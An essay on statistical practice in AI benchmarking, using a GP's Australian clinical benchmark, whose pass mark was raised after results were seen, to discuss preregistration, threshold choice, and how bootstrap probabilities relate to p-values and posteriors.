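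Daniel Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, built *AusClinBench* from the rules that doctors in Australia must follow on subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination and similar matters. He tested 28 models on its 142 questions between July and October 2026. The main score covers 137 questions, because he scores the five with no settled answer separately.

On 10 July 2026, before running any model, he wrote a rule for deciding whether the leading model fails or clears the test. It compares the pass mark with the 95% interval around the highest score:

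- If the whole interval is below the pass mark, models measurably fail.
- If the whole interval is above it, models clear the bar.
- If the interval includes the pass mark, the verdict is undecided and the test needs more questions.

The pass mark was 90%. In July the leading model's whole interval lay below it, so the first release's verdict was that the leading models measurably failed. In early September Epstein added fifteen models, including GPT-6 Astra Pro, which took the lead with an interval that included 90%, so the "fail" verdict no longer held. The best of the July models would still fail at 90%, so the verdict changed because stronger models were added.

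On 7 September, knowing these results, Epstein raised the pass mark to 95%. On clinical grounds, he considered one wrong answer in ten too many for a rule that decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine, and he would defend no more than one in twenty. He describes the figure as his own judgement.

### Which verdict became easier

The table shows how many of the 137 questions the leader must get right for each verdict.

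| Verdict | Pass mark of 90% | Pass mark of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail | 116 or fewer | 125 or fewer |
| Undecided | 117 to 130 | 126 to 135 |
| Models clear the bar | 131 or more | 136 or 137 |

Raising the mark made a "fail" verdict easier to reach and a "clear" verdict harder. In the October release, GPT-6 Astra Pro has 127 right answers, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1 to 96.0%. The verdict is undecided under both marks. Under the old mark, the model was four answers short of clearing and eleven away from failing, while under the new one it is nine short of clearing and two away from failing. When Epstein raised the mark, the leader had only 126 right answers under an answer key he has since corrected, so it was one answer away from failing.

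Epstein argues that changing the mark did not manufacture a conclusion, because the verdict is undecided either way. That is true of the present data, but his rule calls for more questions, and the leader's score of 92.7% lies between the two marks. If the leader kept that score, about 350 questions would be enough for a "fail" at 95%. With about 480, the interval would run from just above 90% to 94.7%, so the choice of mark would decide the verdict, which would be "clear" at the old 90% and "fail" at the new 95%.

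He also discloses an interest in the outcome. The project would continue if the verdict was "fail", and he runs a consultancy that could sell advice on clinical AI.

### How secure the undecided verdict is

If two of the answer keys behind the leader's correct answers are wrong, its score drops to 125 and the verdict becomes "fail". This could easily happen, because Epstein wrote every key himself, independent doctors have yet to review them, and he has already corrected two. One correction was to the key on preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. He had taken a minimum of ten years from a 2017 article, but the national guideline reduced it to five in 2020. Under the old key, 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule.

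The verdict also depends on whichever model scores highest, and a model can come first partly by luck. If 28 equally good models had independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points (roughly that of a 92.7% score on 137 questions), the best score would exceed the true accuracy by about 4.5 points on average. The effect in AusClinBench is probably much smaller, since the models differ widely and only GPT-6 Astra, at 92.0%, comes close to the leader. Epstein acknowledges that the rule does not correct for this bias. The bias makes a "fail" less likely, so it works against the raised pass mark. Testing the winner again on new questions would remove it.

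Repeated checks are another problem, because the rule sets no maximum number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is exactly at the pass mark, a single check with a 95% interval gives a definite verdict about 5% of the time, while checking after each of five equal batches of questions gives one about 14% of the time. With no limit on the number of checks, chance will eventually produce a definite verdict. The usual solution is to fix the maximum number of questions and the schedule of checks in advance, and to use a wider interval at each check.

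### Too many good reasons

Changing a pass mark after the results are known can bias the verdict even when everyone is honest. A doctor could defend a pass mark of 99% for advice that might injure a patient, 95% for a decision about a subsidy, or 80% for a billing suggestion that a clerk will check. Each argument is independent of the scores, but an evaluator who knows that the top score was 92% also knows that only the 80% mark would produce a pass. That knowledge may influence which argument the evaluator chooses. People who dislike a verdict also tend to look harder for faults in the standard than people who like it.

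The timing of the AusClinBench change gives grounds for this suspicion. The number of errors a medical practice can tolerate doesn't depend on the models' answers, so the clinical argument could have been made just as well in July. The change was made when the "fail" verdict no longer held, and it moved the result back towards "fail". The argument also doesn't determine a specific pass mark. If one error in ten is too many, the pass mark should go up, but it could go to 93% or 97%.

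That freedom also counts in Epstein's favour. On the day of the change, the top of the leader's interval was 95.5%, so a pass mark of 96% would have produced a "fail" immediately. He chose a lower mark, which left the verdict undecided.

### When the old standard was wrong

If nobody could change a standard after seeing results, evaluators would have to keep publishing verdicts they knew were wrong. Few people would want Epstein to keep the outdated rheumatic fever key just because he found the mistake late.

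Results often reveal mistakes in the scoring. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a medical safety benchmark, changed its scoring after clinical advisers read the models' answers. Its source data gave every patient with a given condition the same severity, so its labels often disagreed with other references. About two-thirds of the answers that the old scoring had penalised were judged safe in a literature review.

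A planned cut can also turn out to be useless. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares models before and after their tendency to refuse requests is removed. It predicted that the altered models would make fewer low-confidence decisions, defined as those with a confidence of 0.45 or less. In all four groups of results, at most 0.2% of decisions were that low, which left almost nothing to compare. The paper then tried a cut of 0.60, and low-confidence decisions became more common in one of the two models, the opposite of the prediction. It reports both results, labels the second exploratory and counts the prediction as unconfirmed.

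These changes are easier to accept than the AusClinBench one because an outsider can check the fault by looking up the guideline or counting the decisions below 0.45. In the rheumatic fever case, the source also gives the replacement, but 0.60 was still a choice, so the exploratory label matters. A pass mark of 95% depends on one doctor's view of acceptable risk, and another doctor could reasonably disagree without either having made an error.

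A reason independent of the results can justify a new pass mark for future tests, but a verdict from applying that mark to the old results doesn't have the same standing as one from a mark set in advance. The evaluator should keep the original verdict as the official one for those results and show the new verdict beside it.

### Fixing the cut in writing

A dated plan can guard against this, but the date has to be credible. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) fixed its tests before the main run and recorded a hash of the plan, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper acknowledges that this record is self-attested. The only outside timestamp shows that the plan existed before grading, but some of the model outputs already existed by then.

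A plan is more convincing when it leads to unwelcome results. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian benchmark on professional ethics, set thresholds for eight checks and archived each one before computing the result it applied to. Three checks missed their thresholds. Six of the thresholds were archived before answer collection began, which is better protection than setting them after the answers are in.

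A pass mark registered before the results are known can still be worded ambiguously, which leaves a choice to be made afterwards. Singh's audit of compressed models had a registered margin of two percentage points, followed by a phrase about using "the claim's own margin when it states one". Singh first read this as permission to use the claim's margin instead, and the number of claims below the audit's planning threshold went from 1 of 12 to 5. A later ruling reduced it to 4, and that figure was public for ten days before a dated amendment restored the uniform margin, which gave 1 of 11. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity in its own preregistered rule. On one reading a claim about a model fails, and on a narrower reading it is inconclusive. The reading was chosen after the outputs had been seen, but the paper discloses this and gives the totals for both.

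An evaluator can find such gaps beforehand by writing the rule as code and running it on invented scores, including ties and missing results. This method can still fail. AusClinBench's code returns no verdict because 38 of its 7,952 results are missing, so Epstein applied the rule by hand.

### Disclosing the change and showing both verdicts

Disclosing the change takes little effort and lets readers undo it. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures harmful omissions in medical advice, reports both the test it registered and the one it ran. The registered version averaged the scores for each scenario and left out empty replies. The newer version used individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty replies a harm score of 4. Under the registered version, five of the six models met the test for harmful omissions, and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). A reader who thinks an empty reply is harmful can prefer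 the newer analysis, knowing that GPT-5.2's result depends on it.

AusClinBench discloses the old mark, the new one, the date, the reason and the direction of the effect, so readers can work out every verdict under both marks. They still can't tell whether Epstein would have raised the mark if the leader had scored 97%, because disclosing a change doesn't show what the evaluator would have done after other results.

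Showing both verdicts works best when they agree. If they differ, the evaluator should tell readers which one governs before running the next test.

### Testing again on new cases

A fresh test set is the strongest of these safeguards, because the new cut is set before the results on the new cases are known. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what goes on inside language models before they choose an answer, froze its thresholds and used its locked test set once. Three comparisons on 293 pairs failed, and the paper treats the verdict of "not met" as final. Later analysis of other data suggested a more precise hypothesis, but the paper calls it post hoc and says testing it would require a dedicated study with new test data. The researchers did not start one, which shows this safeguard's main drawback, which is that someone has to fund the new test.

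Cortico tested its revised scoring by freezing the new rules and applying them to fresh cases, with criteria set in advance. The first round failed on one group of cases and on agreement between reviewers, and Cortico dropped that group of cases. The failure shows that the criteria could catch a problem. But dropping the group was another decision made after seeing results, so the narrower benchmark needed its own test on new cases.

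AusClinBench's new pass mark has so far been tested on new models but not on new questions. Epstein added three models in October, after raising the mark from 90% to 95%. His rule judges only the leading model, but if it is applied to all 28, raising the mark changes one verdict. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the October models, has an interval of 79.4 to 90.9%, which is undecided at 90% and a "fail" at 95%. A full test would also need new questions, because Epstein already knew how hard models found the old ones when he chose the new mark.

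### Trying a grid of cuts

An evaluator can also check the verdict at several other cuts, as EverydayBench did for its rankings. For a single score with an interval, the interval already gives the verdict at every cut. GPT-6 Astra Pro clears any pass mark below 87.1%, fails any above 96.0%, and is undecided in between.

Grids are more useful when a procedure has several cuts, but a stable result can mean very little. Li and colleagues sorted ten combinations of model and safety benchmark into five groups according to how far each result could be trusted. They then varied three settings, and the group sizes stayed at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 throughout. The grid had almost no chance of showing anything else:

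- One setting was the smallest response to superficial rewording that they would accept, which they tried at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Only one combination, at 0.012, fell between these values, and it failed another check anyway.
- Another was the largest acceptable share of edits that never reached the model, tried at 5, 10 and 20%. After repairs, the actual shares were either 0% or 83%.
- The last was a small number that stops a ratio from becoming enormous. It plays no part in sorting the combinations.

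Li and colleagues disclose that raising the first setting to 0.1 would have moved two combinations, but they consider that value outside the defensible range. Evaluators who publish a grid should also state how many cases lie between its values, because a grid with no cases between its values does not test the verdict.

In other grids, the verdict depends almost entirely on the cut. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether models' stated confidence, from 0 to 100, is related to whether their answers are right. His screen divides each model's answers into high and low confidence, then rates the model's confidence as valid, invalid or indeterminate. An earlier draft split the answers at each model's median confidence. The screen rated 31 of 33 models valid when answers exactly at the median counted as high, but 28 invalid when they counted as low.

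The reversal happened because models give only a few distinct confidence values, nearly all of them high. The typical model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. Many answers therefore have exactly the median confidence, and the rule for ties puts them all in the same group. If they count as low, most of a model's correct answers are classed as low-confidence, and the screen rejects the model for that.

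Cacioli replaced the median with fixed cuts. With the cut at 50, 24 of the 33 models were invalid. Between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were valid, and at 100 most were invalid again. These results are consistent because each cut tests whether confidence is useful for a different decision. A company that sends answers to a human when confidence is below 90 needs only the verdict at 90.

A grid of cuts also gives a poor model more chances to pass. In Cacioli's simulations, models whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy were judged valid in 2 to 4% of trials, and trying six cuts raises that risk. Gemma 3 12B was judged valid at a cut of 95 even though its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 50.5% of the time. Cacioli recommends choosing one cut in advance, preferably the one the deployed system will use. He acknowledges that he settled most of his own protocol on the data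 he reports, so he presents the verdicts as descriptive.

A grid of cuts can't show which cut is right or why the evaluator chose the published one. It holds everything else fixed, so a verdict can stay the same at every cut on the grid and still be wrong because of a bad answer key. The evaluator also chooses the grid's range, and can leave out the cuts at which the verdict would change.

One way to limit that last choice is to derive the range from a known source of uncertainty. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) used three dermatologists' judgements to set the cut for deciding which images in a skin disease collection had the wrong diagnosis. It resampled the three experts 1,000 times and recalculated the cut each time. The cut ranged from about 0.51 to 0.77, and the number of images counted as errors from about 5,300 to 6,500. The ranking of the methods for finding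 such errors stayed the same. However, resampling three experts can produce only ten different panels, so the result is weak evidence of where the cut would fall with other dermatologists.

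## The bootstrap probability that the margin is at or below zero

CleanPatrick resampled its experts, but evaluators more often resample the test items. The bootstrap probability is the share of those resamples in which the margin is at or below zero. Most readers of a verdict want to know the chance that a pass is wrong, and the bootstrap probability can be close to that chance or several times too small.

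### How to calculate it

For a test of n items, each answered under two conditions, the steps are:

1. For each item, subtract the reference result from the score result. The item's two results then stay together as one difference.
2. Draw n items at random from the n observed items, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences of the drawn items. This is the margin of one resample.
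4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B resamples.
5. Count the resamples with a margin of zero or less. If there are r of them, the bootstrap probability is r/B.

In the example with 200 items, the model gained 24 answers, lost 16 and left 160 unchanged. Each draw is therefore a gain with probability 0.12, a loss with probability 0.08 and no change with probability 0.80. With only three outcomes, an evaluator can skip the random draws and add up the exact probability of every combination of g gains and l losses in which g is no larger than l:

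Σ 200! / [g! l! (200 − g − l)!] × 0.12^g × 0.08^l × 0.80^(200 − g − l)

The sum is 0.117, or 0.088 without ties (combinations in which gains and losses are equal). A rule that flags ties should use 0.117, and a rule that passes them should use 0.088.

The probability depends on whether the evaluator keeps the pairs together when resampling. If the two scores were 70% and 66% and the evaluator resampled the two sets of answers separately, the probability would be about 0.21.

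Most published work reports an interval instead of this share. Indeed's recipe, for example, takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled results as a 95% interval. For a margin, the lower end of that interval is above zero when fewer than 2.5% of the resamples are at or below zero.

### Simulation error and zero hits

Random resampling adds error to the estimated share, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/B), where p is the exact share and B is the number of resamples. If p is 0.117, the standard deviation is 0.010 with 1,000 resamples, and about 95% of runs on the same data would give a share between 0.097 and 0.137. With 10,000 resamples, the standard deviation falls to 0.003 and the range narrows to between 0.111 and 0.123.

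If none of the B resamples has a margin at or below zero, r/B is zero, but the exact share may be larger. With an exact share of 0.003, a run of 1,000 resamples would have none at or below zero about 5% of the time. The usual convention is to report (r + 1)/(B + 1), which gives about 0.001 when r = 0 and B = 1,000.

The convention of adding 1 to both counts comes from simulated p-values, where the simulations assume no effect. If that assumption is true, the observed result is equally likely to take any rank among the simulated ones, so adding 1 to both counts gives a valid p-value. This argument doesn't apply to bootstrap resamples, because they scatter around the observed margin, not around zero. For the bootstrap, adding 1 only prevents an estimate of exactly zero, which would wrongly imply that a margin at or below zero is impossible.

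The formula cannot give a value below 1/(B + 1), and this limit can decide a verdict. Scavino Alfaro (2026), in *Decision-aware validation of zero-noise extrapolation in QAOA optimization landscapes*, simulated a method for correcting errors in quantum computing and looked for conditions in which it makes estimates more accurate but leads to worse decisions. The planned rule used 10,000 resamples of 30 runs for each of 540 conditions. Under Holm's correction, which adjusts for making many tests, at least one condition had to reach 0.05/540, or about 0.000093, before any could pass. The smallest possible value was 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, so none passed. When Scavino Alfaro calculated the bootstrap distribution exactly, 14 conditions passed. About 800 more resamples per condition would have brought the limit down to the required level.

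### The chance that a new test would flag the model

More resamples remove the simulation error, but they still come from the same 200 items, so their margins scatter around the observed margin, while the margins of new tests would scatter around the true one. The bootstrap probability therefore matches the flag rate of a new test only if the true margin equals the observed 0.04. If the true margin were 0.01, a new 200-item test would flag the model about 41% of the time, and if it were 0.07, under 2%.

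An evaluator who does not know the true margin has to allow for sampling error in both the test already done and the new one. If they began with no opinion about the margin, they should expect a new test to flag the model about 20% of the time.

The bootstrap probability also varies greatly from test to test. If the true margin were 0.04, the middle half of new tests would give bootstrap probabilities between about 0.03 and 0.28. If the true margin were zero, a bootstrap probability near 0.05 would be about as likely as one near 0.50 or 0.95. With 200 items, the bootstrap probability is not precise enough to justify reporting three decimals.

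### The link to the p-value

A one-sided p-value is the probability of getting a margin at least as large as the observed one if the true margin were zero. In the example, assuming a fifth of answers still changed, the probability of a margin of 0.04 or more is 0.118, almost the same as the bootstrap's 0.117.

The bootstrap probability and the p-value agree because the bootstrap margins scatter around 0.04, and the p-value's hypothetical margins scatter around zero with nearly the same spread and a symmetrical shape. The part of the bootstrap curve at or below zero is therefore a mirror image of the part of the other curve at or above 0.04. Another common p-value comes from the *sign test*, which uses only the 40 changed answers. It is the probability of getting 24 or more heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.134.

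For a plain average over a few hundred independent items with enough changed answers, the bootstrap probability is a good approximation to a one-sided p-value. But a p-value is calculated by assuming that the true margin is zero, so it cannot be the probability that the true margin is zero or less.

### The link to a posterior probability

A *posterior probability* combines the data with a *prior*, which describes what someone believed before seeing the data. If the prior is flat, treating every possible margin as equally likely, and the errors are normally distributed, the posterior probability that the true margin is at or below zero is about 10%. The bootstrap figure is close to this, at 12% counting ties and 9% without them.

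Other priors give very different answers from the same 200 items.

| Belief before the test | Probability that the true margin is zero or less |
|---|---|
| Every margin is equally likely | 10% |
| Margins are usually small, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02 | 25% |
| New versions usually improve, with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.02 | 3% |
| Half of all changes have no effect, and the rest have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 | 58% |

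The last row might apply to a developer who tests many small changes to a prompt. If half of the changes have no effect, an observed margin of 0.04 is weak evidence that a particular change has one, and a change with a true margin of exactly zero still deserves a flag.

An evaluator can run the bootstrap without choosing a prior, but reading the result as the probability that the true margin is at or below zero in effect assumes the prior in the first row. That prior may be reasonable for a new kind of test, but it is hard to defend when the evaluator has seen a hundred similar comparisons and most of the margins were close to zero.

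### When the boundary is curved

*The Problem of Regions* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1998) explains how the bootstrap probability, the p-value and the posterior probability are related when the verdict depends on several quantities. The possible true values of those quantities form a space divided into regions, one for each verdict. The data give an estimated point in that space, and the evaluator wants to know how likely it is that the true point lies in the same region.

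With normally distributed errors, the bootstrap probability of a region is exactly its posterior probability under a flat prior. This bootstrap probability matches the p-value only if the boundary between the regions is flat. The zero boundary for an average is flat, which is why the example worked so well.

Their main numerical example has a curved boundary, the surface of a ball with a radius of 5 in four dimensions. The observed point has a standard error of 1 in every direction and lies 7 units from the ball's centre, so it is 2 units outside the surface. They ask how plausible it is that the true point lies inside the ball.

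| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of bootstrap points that land inside the ball | 0.0120 |
| Either method, if the boundary were flat and 2 units away | 0.0228 |
| p-value | 0.0404 |

The ball's surface curves away from the observed point, so the ball takes up less of the nearby space than a flat-sided region would, and fewer bootstrap points land in it. The curve also raises the p-value. If the true point were on the surface, random error would push the observation outside the ball more often than inside, so an observation 2 units out would be less surprising than with a flat surface. The p-value is more than three times the bootstrap probability.

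Efron and Tibshirani give a correction that needs only a second round of resampling. The evaluator starts from the boundary point nearest to the data, resamples from there, and records the share s that lands on the same side as the data. Let b be the original bootstrap probability and Φ the cumulative normal curve. Then:

corrected p = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − b) − 2Φ⁻¹(s))

If the boundary is flat, s is one half and the correction changes nothing. In the ball example, s is 0.619 and the corrected value is about 0.049, which is slightly too high but much closer to 0.0404. A prior that treats all distances from the centre as equally likely also gives a close value, a posterior probability of 0.0408. Efron and Tibshirani call the flat prior "rather arbitrary", though they say the simple bootstrap is not a bad first guess.

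A rule that combines several margins has a boundary that is not flat. Suppose a model passes only if it beats the reference on both coding and mathematics, and each margin is 1.27 standard errors above zero, as in the example. If the errors are independent, at least one margin is at or below zero in about 19% of resamples. The standard p-value for a claim that both margins are positive is the larger of the two separate p-values, which is 10%. Here the bootstrap probability is nearly twice the p-value, the reverse of the ball example.

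### The dispute over evolutionary trees

Biologists argued about these differences before AI evaluators did. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein proposed using the bootstrap to judge an evolutionary tree built from genetic sequences. Researchers line up the sequences of several species, resample the positions along them, and build a new tree from each resample. If a group of species appears as a single branch in 95% of the new trees, that branch has 95% support.

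Hillis and Bull later claimed that these percentages were consistently too low. According to *Weighted bootstrapping*, a paper on correcting the percentages, Felsenstein and Kishino replied that the pattern came from summarising the evidence with p-values, not from the bootstrap. In 1996, Efron, Halloran and Holmes showed that the percentages can be too high or too low, depending on how the boundaries between possible trees curve near the true tree. They considered Felsenstein's percentages a reasonable first approximation. *A machine-learning-based alternative to phylogenetic bootstrap* points out that the approximation may be poor where the curvature is strong.

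The disagreement was partly about what 95% support should mean. A biologist who wants the probability that the branch is real needs a prior, while one who wants to limit false branches to 5% needs a p-value. The same percentage can be accurate for the first purpose and too low for the second.

A more serious problem has since emerged with large datasets. Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, report that the standard bootstrap can give overly confident support to wrong trees when researchers join hundreds or thousands of stretches of the genome. Different stretches can favour different trees, and correcting for curvature would not fix the problem because the resampling itself leaves out this variation.

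### Rare large losses

Skewed results can also make the bootstrap probability differ from the p-value. Suppose a new AI agent saves one minute on each of 98 tasks and loses 20 minutes on each of two others. The average saving is 0.58 minutes. A resample's average is negative only if it draws the two slower tasks at least five times in total, which happens in 5.1% of resamples.

The p-value calculation assumes that every costly task wastes 20 minutes and that only the frequency of costly tasks is uncertain. If one task in 21 is costly, the true average saving is zero, and a test of 100 tasks would include two or fewer costly ones 14% of the time. The bootstrap probability of 5.1% makes the agent look much safer than this p-value of 14% does, because resampling uses the observed rate of 2% as the true rate.

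The error is usually in the opposite direction when large gains are rare. The match also fails when the resampled scores are not centred on the observed score, as with the AMS score that lay above its own interval.

*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) surveys four corrections for bias and skew, including BCa, which adjusts the percentiles for both. When Indeed tried BCa, it made no measurable difference for plain accuracy but gave a small, consistent improvement for Cohen's kappa, a less simple measure of agreement. An evaluator who scores answers as right or wrong can usually do without such corrections, but the simple bootstrap may be inaccurate for measures of cost, delay or damage.

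### Too few changed answers

Suppose a model gains three answers on a 1,000-item test and loses none. Only those three items bear on which condition is better. A resample has a margin of zero only if it misses all three, which happens 5% of the time. The sign test gives 12.5%, the chance that three fair coins all land heads.

The problem is worse when the sample has no variation. If a model gains all five answers on a five-item test, every resample has the same margin, so the bootstrap probability is zero, while the sign test gives 3.1%. Adding 1 to both the number of resamples at or below zero and the total number of resamples doesn't help, because the result then depends only on how many resamples were drawn. For the same five answers, it is about 0.001 with 1,000 resamples and 0.000001 with a million.

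If two models answer every item equally well, every resample is a tie. The bootstrap probability is then 1 under a rule that flags ties and 0 under a rule that passes them. Neither figure is useful, so an evaluator should report the number of changed answers instead.

### Choosing what to resample

A resample is supposed to imitate a repeat of the evaluation, so the evaluator should draw whole units that a repeat would draw independently. These units are often larger than single items.

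Suppose the 200 items in the example are four questions on each of 50 passages, and the differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.5. Under a normal approximation, resampling questions gives a bootstrap probability of about 0.10, while resampling whole passages with their four questions gives about 0.21. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) had the same problem in *The Margin Knows the Background*, where they placed pictures of birds on different backgrounds. Each bird appeared in four pictures, so they resampled birds rather than pictures.

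Repeated runs raise a similar question. Indeed ran 2,000 simulated tests of a model with a true accuracy of 70%, each on 200 inputs, and built 95% intervals in five ways. For each method, coverage is the share of tests whose interval included the true accuracy, which should be close to 95%.

| Method | Runs per input | Coverage | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs | 1 | 96.0% | 0.127 |
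| Resample inputs and keep all their runs | 5 | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Resample inputs, then resample runs within each | 5 | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Resample inputs and pick one run from each | 5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Take each input's most common answer, then resample inputs | 5 | 0.0% | 0.089 |

Keeping all the runs together gives the narrowest interval with the right coverage. Resampling the runs as well counts the variation between them roughly twice, which widens the interval enough that a correct bootstrap probability of 5% would become about 10%. The simulated runs were almost unrelated to each other, so these differences are larger than they would be for many real benchmarks.

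The last method fails because it measures the accuracy of the most common of several answers, which is right more often than a single answer. Its interval therefore settles around an accuracy above 70%. The method would suit a product that takes a majority vote.

The table also shows that one run per input can be enough for valid coverage. The differences between items already include the chance variation in each answer, so resampling items accounts for it. More runs make the estimate more precise.

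### Variation that every item shares

Resampling items cannot reveal an error that affects all of them. If a language model marks the answers and gives higher marks to the style of one of the two models under test, every resample contains the same bias. The same is true of a prompt that happens to suit one model.

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models whether inputs were unsafe, using 15 wordings of the question. The probability that a model assigned to "unsafe" for a given input varied across the wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. Some of this variation cancels out over many inputs, so these figures do not measure how far an overall score would move. But if rewording the question moved the margin in the 200-item example with a standard deviation of only 0.03, the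 bootstrap probability should be about 0.18, not 0.10. An evaluator who used only one wording could not detect this effect from the data.

When both people and questions vary, the choice of unit can change the verdict. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used results from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who each put questions to language models 50 times with prompts of their own. One comparison asked whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model's agreement with itself a better guide to whether its majority answer is right. On the science questions, the correlation between the two rose by 0.123. Ding gives two intervals for this increase:

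- Resampling people, then questions within each person, gives −0.030 to 0.265.
- Resampling questions gives 0.016 to 0.238.

By the normal curve, these correspond to bootstrap probabilities of about 5% and 1.5%. A reader who checks only whether each interval includes zero would get opposite answers from the two. The first interval is wider partly because only 17 people made this comparison, while there were 180 questions. It is the better guide to what would happen if other people wrote the prompts. The second applies to new questions from much the same people, which is a narrower claim than most readers would have in mind.

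### A cut or reference that is itself an estimate

The margin also depends on the reference, which often comes from a sample too. Suppose a model scores 70% on 200 items and the reference is a rival's published score of 66%. If the evaluator treats 66% as exact, the bootstrap probability is about 0.12. If the rival's score came from a separate sample of 200 items, resampling both samples gives about 0.21. When a score is published without its item results, later users have to use the first calculation, even if they know the second is right.

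A fitted cut raises the same issue, but holding the cut fixed can be correct. Sahoo and colleagues chose their cuts on one set of images and tested them on another. They kept the cuts fixed in their main intervals because they wanted to measure how well those particular cuts worked. When they also resampled the first set and refitted the cuts each time, the intervals became about a tenth wider. In the 200-item example, the same widening would raise the bootstrap probability only from 0.10 to about 0.12.

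In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had good reason to do the opposite and reset the cut in every resample. They studied models that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses a software tool. They set each model's cut at the score that accepts 80% of the correct values, then compared acceptance rates for different kinds of value. Because the 80% is part of their measure's definition, a fixed cut would have changed what the comparison meant from one resample to the next, accepting 78% of correct values in one and 83% in another.

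The bootstrap should treat the cut as it would be treated with new data. A company that has written a cut into its software will apply the same number to the next model, so the bootstrap should hold it fixed. If a paper recommends a method for finding cuts, other users will find their own, so the bootstrap should refit the cut on each resample.

Refitting needs enough cases. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *LLM Features Can Hurt GNNs*, looked for a cut that predicts when adding descriptions written by a language model helps another model classify data. They had nine datasets, and their best cut was 13.8 percentage points on a measure of how informative the descriptions are. Refitting it in 2,000 resamples gave a 95% interval from 0 to 13.8, with the estimate at the top. They report that 60% of the resamples put the cut between 5 and 30, so nearly all the others put it below 5.

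Only two of the nine datasets gained substantially from the descriptions, and about one resample in ten contains neither of them, so it has almost no information about where the gains begin. The bootstrap shows that nine datasets are too few to fix a cut, but the ends of its interval are too crude to use as limits. Wang and Vemuri sensibly recommend their measure only for telling extreme cases apart.

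### A cut chosen after the results

A bootstrap probability does not protect against a cut chosen because of the results. Suppose a model scores 70% and a developer then sets the pass mark at 66%. Resampling the items gives a bootstrap probability of about 0.12, the same as if the developer had set the mark before seeing the score, because every resample uses the same mark.

If the developer set the mark by a rule, an analyst can reapply that rule in each resample. Suppose the rule was to place the mark four points below whatever the model scores. The mark then moves with the score, so the margin is always 0.04 and the bootstrap probability is zero. That zero is no reason to trust the model, because the rule could never have produced a flag.

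The same problem arises when an analyst tries 20 prompts and reports the one with the largest margin. If the analyst picks the best prompt again in each resample and counts how often its margin is at or below zero, that fraction will be tiny even if all 20 prompts are useless, because the largest of 20 margins is nearly always positive by chance. The analyst has to repeat the selection and then test the winner on held-out items. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the original items, so the analyst can choose the prompt, or fit the cut, on the items drawn and measure its performance on the rest.

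This works only for choices that somebody can write down as a procedure. An analyst cannot repeat Epstein's decision to raise the AusClinBench pass mark for each resampled set of questions, because nobody knows what he would have done if the results had been different.

Scavino Alfaro's study ran into the same limit. After the planned bootstrap rule found nothing under Holm's correction, Scavino Alfaro switched to an exact test based on the number of runs in which each effect appeared. Four of the 540 conditions passed. Scavino Alfaro acknowledges that the test's error guarantees do not account for choosing it after the first results, and therefore fixed the new test and the four conditions in writing, then ran each condition 100 more times with fresh random numbers. All four passed again. The new runs settled the direction of the effect, but the typical harm to decisions was still well below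 the size that the original plan had defined as important.

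## Publishing a flag with its uncertainty

To decide whether to flag a model, an evaluator needs a view on what should happen when the evidence is weak, as well as a bootstrap probability. In the 200-item example, the margin is 0.04, the 95% interval runs from −0.022 to 0.102 and the bootstrap probability is about 0.12. An evaluator could publish those figures beside a pass, a flag or an undecided verdict, depending on that view.

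### Four rules and one result

In the table, "strong evidence" means the whole 95% interval lies on one side of zero. For a plain average like this one, that corresponds to a bootstrap probability below 0.025 or above 0.975.

| Rule | Bootstrap probability that leads to a flag | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if the margin is zero or less | About 0.5 or more | No flag |
| Flag only on strong evidence that the true margin is zero or less | Above 0.975 | No flag |
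| Pass only on strong evidence that the true margin is above zero | 0.025 or more | No pass, so a flag |
| Pass or flag only on strong evidence, otherwise undecided | Above 0.975 | Undecided |

The cost rule sets the boundary according to how bad each kind of error is. If a missed flag is nine times as bad as a false one, the rule flags any model whose probability of deserving a flag is at least 0.10. The model's probability is 0.12, so it gets a flag despite its positive margin.

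This treats the bootstrap probability as the probability that the true margin is at or below zero, which assumes a flat prior and independent items. An evaluator who believes new versions usually improve might put the probability at 3%, as in the earlier table of priors, and pass the model.

Even with a flat prior, the flag is a close call. The exact bootstrap probability is 0.117 if ties count against the model and 0.088 if they don't, in which case the model would pass. With only 1,000 resamples, about 4% of runs would give a figure below 0.10 by chance.

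Printing the probability lets readers substitute their own judgment of how much worse a missed flag is than a false one for the evaluator's. On the same assumptions, a probability of 0.117 justifies a flag for anyone who thinks a missed flag is at least 7.5 times as bad as a false one. Someone who thinks it is only five times as bad should pass the model.

### The burden of proof

People may agree on every number in the example and still disagree about the verdict because they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. One person presumes that a model is acceptable until somebody shows otherwise, and another presumes that it is unacceptable until the developer shows otherwise. A more precise bootstrap probability won't settle that disagreement.

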